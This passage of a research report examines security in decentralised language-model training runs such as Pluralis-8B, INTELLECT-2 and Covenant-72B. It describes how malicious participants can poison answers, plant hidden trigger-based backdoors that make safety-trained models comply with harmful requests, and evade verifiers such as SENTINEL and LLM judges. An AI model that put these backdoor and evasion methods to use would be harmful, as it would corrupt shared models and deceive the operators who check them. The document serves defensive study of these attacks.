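Repeating a suspect's work to check it would also have been harder in Pluralis-8B than in Node0, Pluralis's 2025 run. Node0's machines exchanged compressed gradients at every step, which was slow but kept all the copies of a stage identical. In Pluralis-8B, the copies drifted apart between averaging rounds. In a test on a smaller model, having one copy do the first half of a calculation and a different copy do the second half raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps. A checker would therefore have needed the exact parameters the suspect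 was using at the time, and would have had to get them from the suspect.

Avraham and colleagues report no attack on the run. The contrast with IOTA, which collapsed almost at once when it opened, is encouraging but has several possible explanations. Pluralis screened machines and admitted only 60 at a time. It also seems to have offered volunteers a public ranking and no money, which gave them little reason to fake work.

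### Tests with machines that crash

Avraham and colleagues tested how Agora handles failures by cutting off up to five simulated volunteers while those volunteers were sending parameters. The remaining machines still completed more than 90% of the exchange. In another test, with a 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers made some machines stall or quit during averaging, and in some phases they did this every round. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed a round, and recovered once the faulty machines were gone.

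These tests provide little evidence about malicious participants, because none of them included a machine that sent false values. A crashed machine sends nothing, so it doesn't corrupt the average of the others, but false values that arrive on time and in the right format go into the average. The tests do suggest that saboteurs could easily slow learning by making their machines fail on purpose. If three of a stage's 16 machines failed this way, participation would drop to 81%, which is below the level at which learning slowed.

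### Earlier work on dishonest pipeline workers

*Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to route work around crashed machines in a pipeline. It says that a malicious machine could stop a model from learning by sending random results, and that, as of September 2025, work on training large language models with Byzantine participants was "non-existent".

That was not quite right. A year earlier, Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had shown that one malicious middle stage could keep a language model from learning by flipping signs or adding noise. The usual defences compare many versions of the same update, but they pointed out that a single pipeline has nothing to compare, since each stage gets its input from only one predecessor. They proposed a method that would catch every such attack. According to Dolatabadi and colleagues, it gives every worker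 a duplicate that repeats its work, which halves the speed of the run. Macrocosmos had also designed its checks for IOTA by then. But Blagoev and colleagues were right that the field had little to offer, particularly for a run that could not repeat much of the work.

### How SENTINEL spots false results

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to avoid the duplication. It places trusted programs called verifiers between the stages. Trainers already receive everything that passes from one stage to the next, so they can also serve as verifiers, on ordinary processors.

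For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average m of the results that workers send forward:

m ← βm + (1 − β) · (average of the stage's latest results)

With β = 0.9, the latest results make up a tenth of the new average. A second running average, with β = 0.8, covers the gradients that travel back through the pipeline. The verifier uses four measures of how far each worker's result is from the running average, including the average difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign.

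Honest results also differ from the average, so the verifier compares each distance Γ with recent distances for honest work. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of those distances fall, it flags a worker when

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

Suppose the three values are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, and k is 1.5. The verifier then flags any distance of 0.26 or more, or of 0.14 or less. It adjusts k to keep false alarms at a low target rate, such as 1%. A worker is banned after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation.

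One false result can make honest workers in later stages look malicious, because they compute with bad input. When a verifier flags a worker, it therefore alerts the verifiers in later stages, which do not count the resulting errors against any worker. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with the running average. Training continues, and the attacker gets no sign of having been detected.

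### What SENTINEL caught and what it missed

In the main experiments, 128 workers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. A quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of those attacked at a time, or about one worker in 16. Without protection, attackers who sent zeros forward raised the final loss from 3.82 to 11.76. With SENTINEL, the final loss was 3.81, and the verifiers banned these attackers after 6.5 steps on average. SENTINEL caught every attacker in 11 of the 12 attacks on forward results, and 92% of the attackers in the other.

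It did worse on gradients. It caught none of the attackers in four of the 12 gradient attacks, including one in which they reversed the sign of every number. This is probably because gradients for different texts point in different directions and nearly cancel out, which leaves a running average close to zero. A reversed gradient is then as far from the average as an honest one.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm. These four attacks produced losses between 3.89 and 3.99. At a loss of 3.99, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 16% lower than at 3.82. The model would be far from ruined, but this would be a disappointing result after weeks of volunteers' computing.

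They also offer a proof that undetected attackers can push training off course only by an amount proportional to the detection threshold. But the proof has a gap. It shows that a small enough change always escapes detection, then treats that size as the largest change that can escape. It doesn't rule out a large change that the distance measures don't detect, such as a reversed gradient.

Other tests mixed several kinds of attack, with 37.5% of the workers in each stage malicious:

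| Model | Attackers caught | Accused workers who were attackers | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 0.6 billion | 92% | 84% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama 4, 0.4 billion | 92% | 74% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1 billion | 97% | 95% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama 3, 4 billion | 69% | 95% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

The models stayed close to their normal loss, even though SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers in the largest model. In some tests it also wrongly flagged many honest workers, who in an open run would be volunteers losing their places. Detection remained reliable until about 60% of the attackers acted together, after which false positives rose sharply. SENTINEL caught every attacker in a test where the attackers knew the method and kept their own running averages to stay close to the verifier's.

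Dolatabadi and colleagues report 12,966 tokens per second with SENTINEL and 6,483 with duplicated work. The second figure is exactly half the first, so the comparison shows how much SENTINEL saves over duplication, but not how much slower it is than an unprotected run. SENTINEL's calculations are simple, so the slowdown is probably small.

### Could SENTINEL have protected Pluralis-8B?

Avraham and colleagues do not mention SENTINEL, although Dolatabadi is also a main author of their paper, so Pluralis-8B probably ran without it. The run already had much of what SENTINEL needs. Pluralis seems to have controlled the trainers. It also ran the first 5,000 steps on its own machines, which would have given SENTINEL the period with only honest workers that it needs to learn what normal results look like. But each trainer handled fewer than three pieces of text per step, so running averages kept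 separately by each trainer would have been noisy.

SENTINEL also requires an honest majority in every stage. If more than half of a stage's workers look suspicious, it attributes this to a change in the training and clears them all. Volunteers ran 12 of the 16 machines in each middle stage, so an attacker who controlled nine of them could have used this rule to get them cleared. Placing workers at random makes such a concentration less likely. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers a run can then have while every stage very probably keeps its honest majority. For five stages of 16 machines and 95% confidence, it allows nine attackers out of 80. The formula is conservative, so the true limit is higher, though still well below half.

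SENTINEL also does not cover the averaging of parameters, the step where a single dishonest participant could have done the most damage in Pluralis-8B. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest using an existing robust averaging rule for that step. They showed that SENTINEL still works alongside two such rules, but did not test the combination against an attack on the averaging. They also do not address hidden behaviours that only a rare input would trigger.

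The verifiers themselves have to be trustworthy. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the cost of a trainer at about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a graphics card, so 745 trainers would cost about $110,000 over 40 days. A start-up can afford to run them itself. A run without an operator would have to give the role to volunteers, and Dolatabadi and colleagues leave for future work how to keep those volunteers honest.

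## Post-training with untrusted workers

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions, works through problems and refuses dangerous requests. In one kind of post-training, reinforcement learning, strangers can do most of the computing without changing the model's parameters. They run the current model and send its answers to a trainer they do not control, which uses them to update the model. Prime Intellect, which had kept strangers' machines out of INTELLECT-1, opened its next run in this way in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

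### Why answers are safer to accept than updates

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem many times, and the trainer makes the successful attempts more likely. INTELLECT-2 used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. If an answer earns reward r, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

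A = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose the model answers a maths problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The trainer then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

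If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Prime Intellect discarded such groups and asked the workers for more, which is one reason the workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer. The work also suits scattered machines, because workers never exchange data with one another and writing answers takes less memory than training. Workers don't need the latest version of the model either. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on answers from a version up to four steps old went as well as training on answers from the current one.

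The main security advantage is that checking an answer is faster than generating it. A language model writes one token at a time, and the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. A checker already has the finished text and can process all of it in a single pass, which Prime Intellect says is up to 100 times faster. By contrast, checking a pseudo-gradient can take as long as computing it.

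A false answer also does less direct damage than a false pseudo-gradient. A worker who sends one can't set the average of the updates to any value they like, because the trainer computes the gradients itself. And an answer is readable text, whereas a pseudo-gradient is billions of numbers with no obvious meaning.

### INTELLECT-2's checks, in order

Anyone with suitable hardware could install Prime Intellect's worker software. The software tested the machine, registered it on a shared ledger and waited for an invitation from a central program. The worker then downloaded the current model from the company's relay servers and compared the file's checksum with the official one. This check protected honest workers from being penalized for using a corrupted copy.

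After a worker had submitted its answers, validators run as part of the trusted system applied these checks:

1. **Computation.** TOPLOC tests whether the stated model really processed the text.
2. **Ending.** Long answers cost more to write, so a worker might cut them short. An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with the model's stop token, and the model had to give that token a probability above 0.1.
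3. **Choice of tokens.** A worker could write the answer with a small, cheap model and run the large one over it only to pass TOPLOC. The large model would then find many of the tokens very unlikely, so validators looked at how the probabilities were distributed.
4. **Choice of questions.** A formula based on the worker's address and the training step determined its questions. Validators repeated the calculation to make sure that nobody had picked easy ones.
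5. **Reported values.** Rewards and other numbers had to lie within set limits.
6. **File format.** The trainer had to be able to load the file without crashing.

If a file failed, the worker lost its deposit and its place in the run.

Like Verde and Psyche, TOPLOC has to deal with honest machines rounding numbers differently. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found in *TOPLOC* that rounding mostly changes the small numbers inside a model and leaves the large ones almost unchanged. So once every 32 tokens, the worker takes the list of numbers the model computes just before it chooses a token, and records the 128 largest and their positions. The validator runs its own copy of the model over the text and compares the results, allowing for small differences.

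To save space, the worker sends the 128 values and positions as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through them. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full lists in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A 10,000-token answer needs about 81 kilobytes of proof.

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the worker and validator used different processors. But these tests covered the changes a dishonest supplier would make to save money. TOPLOC only shows that the model processed a text, so a person could write a text by hand, run the right model over it and send a valid proof. Only the checks on endings and token probabilities could catch this.

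### What checking cost and what it missed

Producing the proofs slowed the workers by about 1%. Validation usually took less than a minute, while the trainer needed about 22 minutes for each round. Validators saved time by checking random subsets of the data. At the top validation speed Prime Intellect gives, checking all the data would have added roughly another 1% to the workers' computing. A zero-knowledge proof would have been far too slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would need about 23 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

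In principle, these checks could also reject false files even if most workers were malicious, because validators judge each file by itself. The run did depend on honest validators. Prime Intellect served as the validator, trained and distributed the model, and could admit or expel workers. INTELLECT-2 was therefore partly permissionless by the definition used here.

The check on rewards was the weakest. Workers ran the model's code for programming problems on their own machines and reported the results. A worker could have reported a reward of 1, which is within the limits, for a program that failed its tests. Prime Intellect does not describe validators marking the answers again. Doing so for maths would have taken very little compute, so the gap looks easy to close there at least.

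Prime Intellect gives no figures for rejected files or attempted attacks. Epoch AI puts the number of nodes at more than 800, which made INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. There were probably far fewer independent participants. The paper thanks 18 contributors by name, at least two of whom seem to be among its own authors.

Taking part also required more than a typical consumer computer. The model's parameters filled 62 gigabytes, so a volunteer with 24-gigabyte cards needed at least three. Workers downloaded a new copy of them after each update, at an average of about 590 megabits per second.

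### A small gain, then a central run

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which was already one of the best open reasoning models of its size. After two weeks of experiments and training, the scores had moved only slightly:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
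| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The largest gain, on AIME 2024, is worth less than one question on a 30-question exam. Prime Intellect says there was little left to improve because QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. The model also didn't learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the aims. The run is good evidence that strangers can supply usable answers at low cost, but it is little help in judging how much an open run can improve a model.

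Six months later, the company trained its next model without outside workers. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. The company trained it for two months on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 processors. It scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 88.0% on AIME 2025. It started from a different model than its predecessor did, so the improvement over that predecessor doesn't show that central training works better.

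Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), gives no reason for the return to one site. The overhead of checking is an unlikely reason, since it had been so low. The company's business may be a better explanation. The announcement promotes a hosted service for customers to train their own models, which became generally available in May 2026, according to Sacra's market-research profile *Prime Intellect*.

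But the new run would have been harder to check. INTELLECT-3 learned to search the web and to repair software over as many as 200 turns. TOPLOC could confirm that the model had processed a search result, but not that the result was genuine. The cluster also updated the model while it was still writing an answer, so a validator would have had to know which version wrote each part. Prime Intellect could have solved these problems, or avoided them by giving outside workers simpler tasks. Nothing in the announcement suggests that these problems were why it didn't use outside workers.

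INTELLECT-3 still relied partly on decentralised computing, because its programming exercises drew heavily on SYNTHETIC-2, a dataset that Prime Intellect had generated on machines spread across the internet. INTELLECT-3 wrote its own solutions, so outsiders had little room to influence its answers through the dataset. A central run that learned directly from answers generated elsewhere would be much more exposed to tampering.

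### Poisoned answers in "Hail to the Thief"

Some reinforcement learning systems have no trusted trainer. Participants share their answers, and each trains its own model on everyone's answers. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) name SAPO, also from 2025, as an example already in real use, although they knew of no active system that paid its participants. Two of the three researchers work at Gensyn, the company behind Verde.

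Researchers tested what a malicious participant could do by sharing correct answers that contained extra text. GRPO is vulnerable to this because it gives the whole answer one score. If the final result is right, the trainer reinforces every token in the answer, including any that have nothing to do with the problem.

In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious, so the attacker fraction was 25%. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and practised either school-level maths or programming. Blagoev and colleagues ran each experiment five times, for 100 rounds of training, and measured how often the honest participants' models picked up the planted behaviour. They tried four kinds:

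| Planted behaviour | Effect on honest models | Check on token probabilities | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false sum, 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% | Failed | Stopped it after about 50 rounds |
| Use of an outside code library | More than 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | More than twice the normal length | Failed | Failed |

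The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters. When all participants answered the same questions, the phrase stopped spreading once the share of poisoned answers was very low. But when participants chose their own questions, the false sum spread almost as well with a smaller share of attackers, because the attacker supplied every answer to the questions it chose. INTELLECT-2's rule for assigning questions would have made this harder.

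The check on token probabilities rejects an answer if any token is outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. It takes little compute but works only if all participants have the same model. The false sum passed because even a model that can add gives "5" some small probability. INTELLECT-2's check of token probabilities uses the same principle, but it looked at the overall distribution, so it might have missed a few odd words in an answer of several thousand tokens.

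The judge was a separate language model with 14 billion parameters that read each answer and looked for anything wrong or suspicious. It let through 1.5% of the answers with the false sum and 3.75% of those with the planted phrase. But it accepted only about 75% of honest, high-quality solutions, so a quarter of the good work would have earned no reward. A judge that did not reason before giving its verdict accepted 95% of the honest solutions and 86% of those with the planted phrase. Even a judge with 32 billion parameters missed the phrase 37% of the time. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who write their answers to fool the judge.

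The long answers got past both defences because the model had generated them itself and they were correct. A limit on length would contain the problem, but the right limit depends on the task. INTELLECT-2 partly addressed this by deducting 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below a target length. A correct answer that ran 2,000 tokens over the target would have lost 0.6 of its reward of 1, provided the worker reported the reward honestly.

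Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter defence, in which each participant publishes the random numbers it uses to choose tokens, and all machines use reproducible operations like Verde's. Anyone could then regenerate an answer exactly. This would stop participants from choosing among many genuine answers, but it would bring back the slowdown that TOPLOC was designed to avoid.

### One participant against a model's safety training

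In other systems, participants train the model themselves. Each one fine-tunes a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which averages them. Federated learning usually works this way, so that hospitals or companies can train a model together without showing one another their records. INTELLECT-1 combined its pseudo-gradients in a similar way.

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that malicious participants could weaken a model's safety training in this setting just by training on unsafe examples. The server had trouble telling their updates from honest ones. In *Ghost in the Cloud* (2026), Tang, Tang and colleagues asked whether a single participant could weaken safety training while the server was trying to detect the attack.

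Their server tested each participant's model on ordinary tasks and rejected those that did poorly. It also gave each model harmful requests and rejected any that complied. Together, these checks worked well against a crude attack. Tang and colleagues then designed an attack that makes the model comply with harmful requests only when they contain a secret trigger. Without the trigger, the model refuses harmful requests and is as capable as before, so it passes both checks.

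The attack was tested on three safety-trained models, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families. The harmful behaviour ended up in the shared model and worked in 80% of attempts. The checks detected the attack only 7% of the time. One participant has less influence in a larger group, so the result doesn't show that a single attacker could succeed in a very large run.

Better filters may help. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) describes a defence that checks participants' changes to the model for signs of malicious training. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with 30% of participants malicious, it made the resulting models safer with little loss of usefulness. But it was built to recognise harmful training data, and an attacker who knows the filter can look for changes it misses.

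### Good scores and hidden behaviour

A run can therefore finish on time and produce a model that scores well on benchmarks but contains behaviour an attacker planted. Benchmarks test models on ordinary questions. If a phrase that triggers the behaviour appeared in one question out of a million, a test of 10,000 questions would have about a 1% chance of including it. An attacker can make that chance far smaller by choosing an unusual phrase.

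Most of the evidence on Byzantine tolerance concerns sabotage, in which the attacker wants the model to fail. The tests of BTARD and SENTINEL measured the model's accuracy or loss, and Gauntlet also relies on loss. These measures are reasonable ways to detect sabotage, but they may miss an attacker who wants people to use the model and so has reason to keep its scores high.

Neither attack study tested pretraining. "Hail to the Thief" covers reinforcement learning on small models, and "Ghost in the Cloud" covers attacks that undermine a model's existing safety training, which a base model doesn't have. The rest of the run or post-training might also erase behaviour planted early in pretraining.

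Pretraining may nevertheless be vulnerable. Tang and colleagues' attack works despite the kind of averaging that INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used, so averaging alone is not enough protection. An attacker could also join late, as in the cost estimate for Covenant-72B. And the operator of an open pretraining run sees only pseudo-gradients, which are much harder to inspect than written answers. Attackers could probably plant hidden behaviour in such a run, but nobody has measured how many participants it would take at the size of Covenant-72B.

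### What a defender can do after training

The 2024 study of federated tuning recommends that the server give the finished model another round of safety training on examples the server generates itself. This can be done without identifying the malicious participants, and many open projects could do it easily, since the operator often carries out the final stages alone. It should work well against a general weakening of the model's refusals. A secret trigger is harder to remove, because the new examples will not contain it, and the model can learn to refuse all of them without changing what it does when the trigger appears.

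Searching for the trigger is difficult too. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until someone triggers it. Ordinary models also have many harmless behaviours that work the same way, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish", so a search for triggers would produce many false alarms.

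According to the essay, a backdoor in the training data is comparatively easy to find if the defender has the data. This favours reinforcement learning with a trusted trainer. The operator of a run like INTELLECT-2 can keep every answer, along with the address of the worker who sent it. If a worker turns out to be malicious, the operator can search that worker's answers for a pattern, return to a copy of the model saved before those answers arrived, and train again without them. Covenant-72B's operator could likewise keep each participant's pseudo-gradients and retrain without some of them. But every later pseudo-gradient was computed from a model that already included the bad ones, so the participants would have to repeat all the training from that point on.

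## Is security pushing runs toward vetted groups? The cases compared

Fear of malicious participants has changed how developers build open runs, but it has not pushed the field as a whole back to vetted groups. If it had, runs that opened with weak defences would have been attacked and closed, and later runs would have been more restricted than earlier ones. IOTA did close after being attacked, but Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B stayed open until they finished.

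The table compares five pretraining runs. A dash marks a blank, where the developers gave no figure.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Orion-100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Oct–Nov 2024 | 2025 | Sept 2025 to early 2026 | May–June 2026 | 2026, two days |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion | 1.1 billion |
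| Operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²² | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Who could join | Renters of approved servers | Screened providers | Anyone | Anyone, up to 60 machines at a time | No outsiders |
| Hardware per participant | 8 H100s | 64 H100s at first | 8 B200s | One 24 GB graphics card | One A100 |
| Who admitted machines | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Nobody | Pluralis | Macrocosmos |
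| Who scored updates | Nobody | Nobody | One validator | Nobody | Not needed |
| Who did the averaging | Participants | Participants | Participants | Pluralis | Macrocosmos |
| Attacker fraction tested | – | – | – | – | – |
| Security overhead | None, no checks | – | At most 31% of updates discarded, plus the validator's costs | – | None, no strangers |

For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues measured about a fifth more computing than the rule of thumb gives.

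### What the blanks mean

None of the five developers tested how many attackers its run could survive. Researchers tested BTARD with almost half of the peers malicious and SENTINEL with up to 37.5%, but only on models with at most 4 billion parameters, smaller than any in the table. Nobody knows how strong the runs' defences were, so we can't check whether the runs with weaker defences were also more restricted.

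On average, 31% of the updates that participants submitted to Covenant-72B never reached the model. This is the only figure for overhead, and it is a rough upper limit. Some of the unused updates were spare capacity, because Lidin and colleagues set up the system to have slightly more active participants than it needed, so that someone could quickly replace a participant who dropped out. The share lost to rejecting bad work was therefore probably lower. The validator's own computing adds to the overhead, but they give no figure for it. A developer could not find the numbers to compare the overhead of checking strangers with that of keeping a whitelist.

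### Evidence that security closes runs

IOTA is the best evidence that security is pushing runs toward vetted groups. Quinque and colleagues expected its open launch in June 2025 to test the system's reliability, speed and incentives at internet scale. The launch collapsed, and Macrocosmos ran its next large model on rented machines. But Cruz blames overload as well as attacks, so the system might have closed even if every user had been honest.

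The trusted roles also support the security explanation. Pluralis kept control of admission and averaging even though it wanted volunteers, and Covenant-72B depended on a single validator. Avraham and colleagues write that the network should be leaderless during training but that "participation cannot be unconditional". They designed their admission program, the Authorizer, to check whether a machine is powerful enough, whether others can reach it, whether its software is unmodified, and whether it belongs to an account that Pluralis could later bar. The last two checks are meant to guard against malicious participants.

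The table shows a shift toward openness between 2024 and 2026, but each developer's own history is less encouraging. Prime Intellect and Nous Research had both said they wanted open participation, yet neither followed its whitelisted run with an open pretraining run. Prime Intellect opened only the answer-writing part of INTELLECT-2, then trained INTELLECT-3 in one cluster. Macrocosmos went from an open run to a closed one. The shift comes from two other companies, Covenant AI and Pluralis, and it shows that open runs became possible, but not that developers who started with a whitelist grew confident enough to drop it.

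### Evidence against

Covenant-72B, the largest completed pretraining run in the table, had no whitelist. Consilience had one, but it used less computing power and stopped far short of its target. This is the opposite of what we would expect if openness made large runs unworkable.

Pluralis-8B is even harder to reconcile with the idea that weak protection forces runs to close. Pluralis could not check whether an admitted machine was doing honest work, yet it let in many people the team did not know, and the run finished with little visible harm to the model.

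Security also had little to do with who was left out. Pluralis refused 3.33 million requests to join, 89% because the run was full and 10.5% because the requests were malformed. All other reasons, including modified or outdated software and unreachable machines, made up less than 0.5%. Machines that failed to get in often retried thousands of times, so these percentages don't show how many machines were refused for each reason. Half a percent would be more than 16,000 requests, which could have come from many machines or a handful. A skilled attacker whose software passed the check would not appear among the refusals. Even so, a run that turned people away mainly for security would probably have produced a different pattern of refusals.

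### Who had to be trusted

The table can also be read as showing a shift in who must be trusted. Whitelisted runs control who joins, while open runs control who validates, averages and admits. Covenant-72B, for example, could work with dishonest participants as long as the validator could recognise bad updates, but everyone had to trust the validator.

It fits Pluralis-8B only partly. Pluralis stopped volunteers from falsifying the averaging, but nobody scored the results and parameters they sent, so Pluralis had to trust that these were genuine. The run therefore depended on an honest operator and mostly honest volunteers.

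Operators already had some of this power before runs opened. Prime Intellect controlled the software in INTELLECT-1, and Nous Research decided who could join Consilience. Covenant AI and Pluralis removed one restriction but kept much of the control earlier operators had. Developers have opened participation faster than they have opened the trusted roles.

In a consortium of ten universities, the members can watch one another, and no single member needs to control everything. A run with thousands of anonymous participants and one validator is more open to newcomers, but its trusted group is much smaller, so it can depend more on one party. The break between Covenant AI and Bittensor, which came after training had ended, shows how quickly such a party can leave.

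It may soon be clearer why operators keep these roles. Pluralis reserved the first stage of the pipeline for its own machines, partly because that stage needed stability and fast connections. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, a new way of storing the parameters made the stage about 50% lighter, which Avraham and colleagues say could open it to volunteers. If Pluralis still keeps the stage to itself once ordinary machines can handle it, security will be a more convincing explanation.

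Covenant AI's plans are less clear. Lidin and colleagues list widening the range of participants as future work, but also "exploring alternatives to trustless peer participation". They do not explain the alternatives. They might mean working with participants who have some reason to trust one another, which would be a step toward vetting.

### Price, connections, reliability and money

Pluralis lists malicious behaviour among the difficulties of training on volunteers' machines, along with mixed hardware, slow and distant connections, and machines that drop out. Any of the other three could lead a developer to restrict who can join a run, even if every participant were honest.

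Hardware prices clearly affected who took part. Covenant-72B needed eight B200s per participant and was short of participants. Lidin and colleagues had to hold the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps because the run took longer than planned to reach its token target. Pluralis-8B needed one graphics card per participant and had too many applicants. Two-thirds of the internet addresses that asked to join never got in. But price does not explain whitelists, because a run can require expensive machines and still accept anyone who has them, as Covenant-72B did.

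The price of joining a run is also connected to security. A pipeline lets people join with a single card, but it is harder to defend than a data-parallel run like Covenant-72B. Participants in a data-parallel run need bigger machines, but each produces a separate update that a validator can score. Some of the exclusion that seems to be due to price may therefore come from developers choosing a design that is easier to protect.

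Connection speed is an explanation more independent of security. Avraham and colleagues calculated that a volunteer's machine might need 113 to 186 megabits per second, depending on the number format used for averaging, and set the minimum at 200. In their simulation of 16 volunteers with different connections, fewer than 15% of averaging attempts were incomplete at 200 megabits per second, and the share was higher at 100 and 50. In the real run, machines with connections well above the minimum did no more work than those just above it. The minimum was therefore about what the engineering required, and it excludes many homes whether or not their owners are honest.

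Reliability explains much of Pluralis's control. After volunteers joined, lookups in the directory that machines used to find one another took about nine to ten times as long, and averaging in the middle stages took up to eight times as long. Adding more copies of a stage would also have increased the risk that they drifted apart. These are good reasons to admit machines gradually, limit their number and leave averaging to fast, stable ones.

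The same arrangement protects against both unreliable and malicious machines, so its existence is weak evidence of the operator's motive. One test is what the operator would drop if everyone were honest. Pluralis would probably still have limited admission and done the averaging, but it would have had less need to check for modified software. Nous Research would have had much less reason to screen providers for Consilience, although it might have kept the size requirement. By this test, reliability explains most of the restrictions in Pluralis-8B, and security explains a large part of Consilience's whitelist.

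Lack of money, by contrast, should push developers toward openness, because strangers bring their own machines. At Cruz's lowest price, the 48 processors used for Orion-100B cost $60 an hour, or about $2,900 for two days. Training on 1 trillion tokens at the same speed would cost about $2.3 million, including the pauses for synchronisation. Macrocosmos stopped the run to save money, and it already worked on a network that pays outside contributors. It still rented the machines, which suggests that reliability, security or both mattered more than the savings.

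Losing funding can still end an open run, even if nobody attacks the model. Covenant-72B's participants earned tokens whose value depended on the market. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Bittensor's currency fell 15% after Covenant AI announced its departure, then recovered part of the loss. A larger fall in the middle of training could have driven away participants who were counting on the income.

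### Why has nobody reported sabotage?

No developer in the table has reported that an attacker ruined its finished model or planted something in it. This could be because the defences were good, because no one attacked, or because attacks went unnoticed.

INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Orion-100B provide almost no evidence on this question. Screening or renting the machines kept most potential attackers away, so the runs never tested what would happen if one got in.

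Pluralis-8B had so few defences that they can't be the main reason the run showed no obvious sabotage. Crude sabotage would probably have shown up in the loss, so there were probably few determined vandals. A subtle attack could have gone unnoticed. The conventional run that Avraham and colleagues used for comparison might have revealed a small amount of harm, but it stopped at step 27,000, so they had nothing to compare the remaining 33,000 steps with.

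Covenant-72B had a working filter, and its developers had already encountered participants who cheated in the earlier network. The validator probably stopped some bad work, but Lidin and colleagues do not distinguish dishonest updates from late or poor ones. They judge the final model by ordinary benchmarks, which could miss a backdoor.

The known attacks were also all on Bittensor, which pays participants, whereas Pluralis seems to have offered only a public ranking. The sample is too small to prove anything, but it fits the idea that most attackers so far have wanted payment for work they did not do. Such people may damage a model through carelessness, but they have no reason to hide a backdoor in it.

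That could change as the models become more useful. Covenant-72B was about as good as a model from 2023, so an attacker would have gained little by corrupting it. A run that produced a model for banks or government offices would be a better target, and its attackers would have more reason to stay hidden.

There have also been too few open runs to learn much from their success. INTELLECT-2, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B all finished without known sabotage. If each open run had the same chance p of serious sabotage, and someone always noticed it, the chance of three clean runs would be (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. Three successes therefore can't rule out even a high risk, especially since detection is far from perfect in practice. The record is better evidence that runs can survive crude attacks than that serious attackers are rare.

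### Other open projects

The runs in the table are not a random sample. They are mostly large and well documented, and small or abandoned projects are easy to miss. But several other projects of 2025 and 2026 also let strangers in:

- In 2025, Lidin and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with no central registration or approval. Gauntlet scored the updates.
- INTELLECT-2 took written answers from strangers and used TOPLOC and other checks to reject false ones.
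- Teutonic takes complete models and compares each with the current best, so a poor one simply loses.
- Train at Home is an app that Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* offers for "permissionless contribution" to training. The TAO Daily reports that it launched in December 2025 and opened to anyone with a Mac in February 2026. Cruz does not explain how it deals with false updates.
- RL Swarm lets each participant train a separate model, so nobody can overwrite anyone else's.
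- CrowdGPT has published a checksum for the model that participants download, but its model card describes no check on what they send back.

RL Swarm comes from Gensyn, the company behind Verde. According to Gensyn's write-up, *RL Swarm*, anyone can install the software, load a small model (for example, one with 1.5 billion parameters) and connect to other participants. They do reinforcement learning together and exchange messages, but each trains its own model. Gensyn calls the system "fully open and permissionless" and says it runs on an ordinary laptop.

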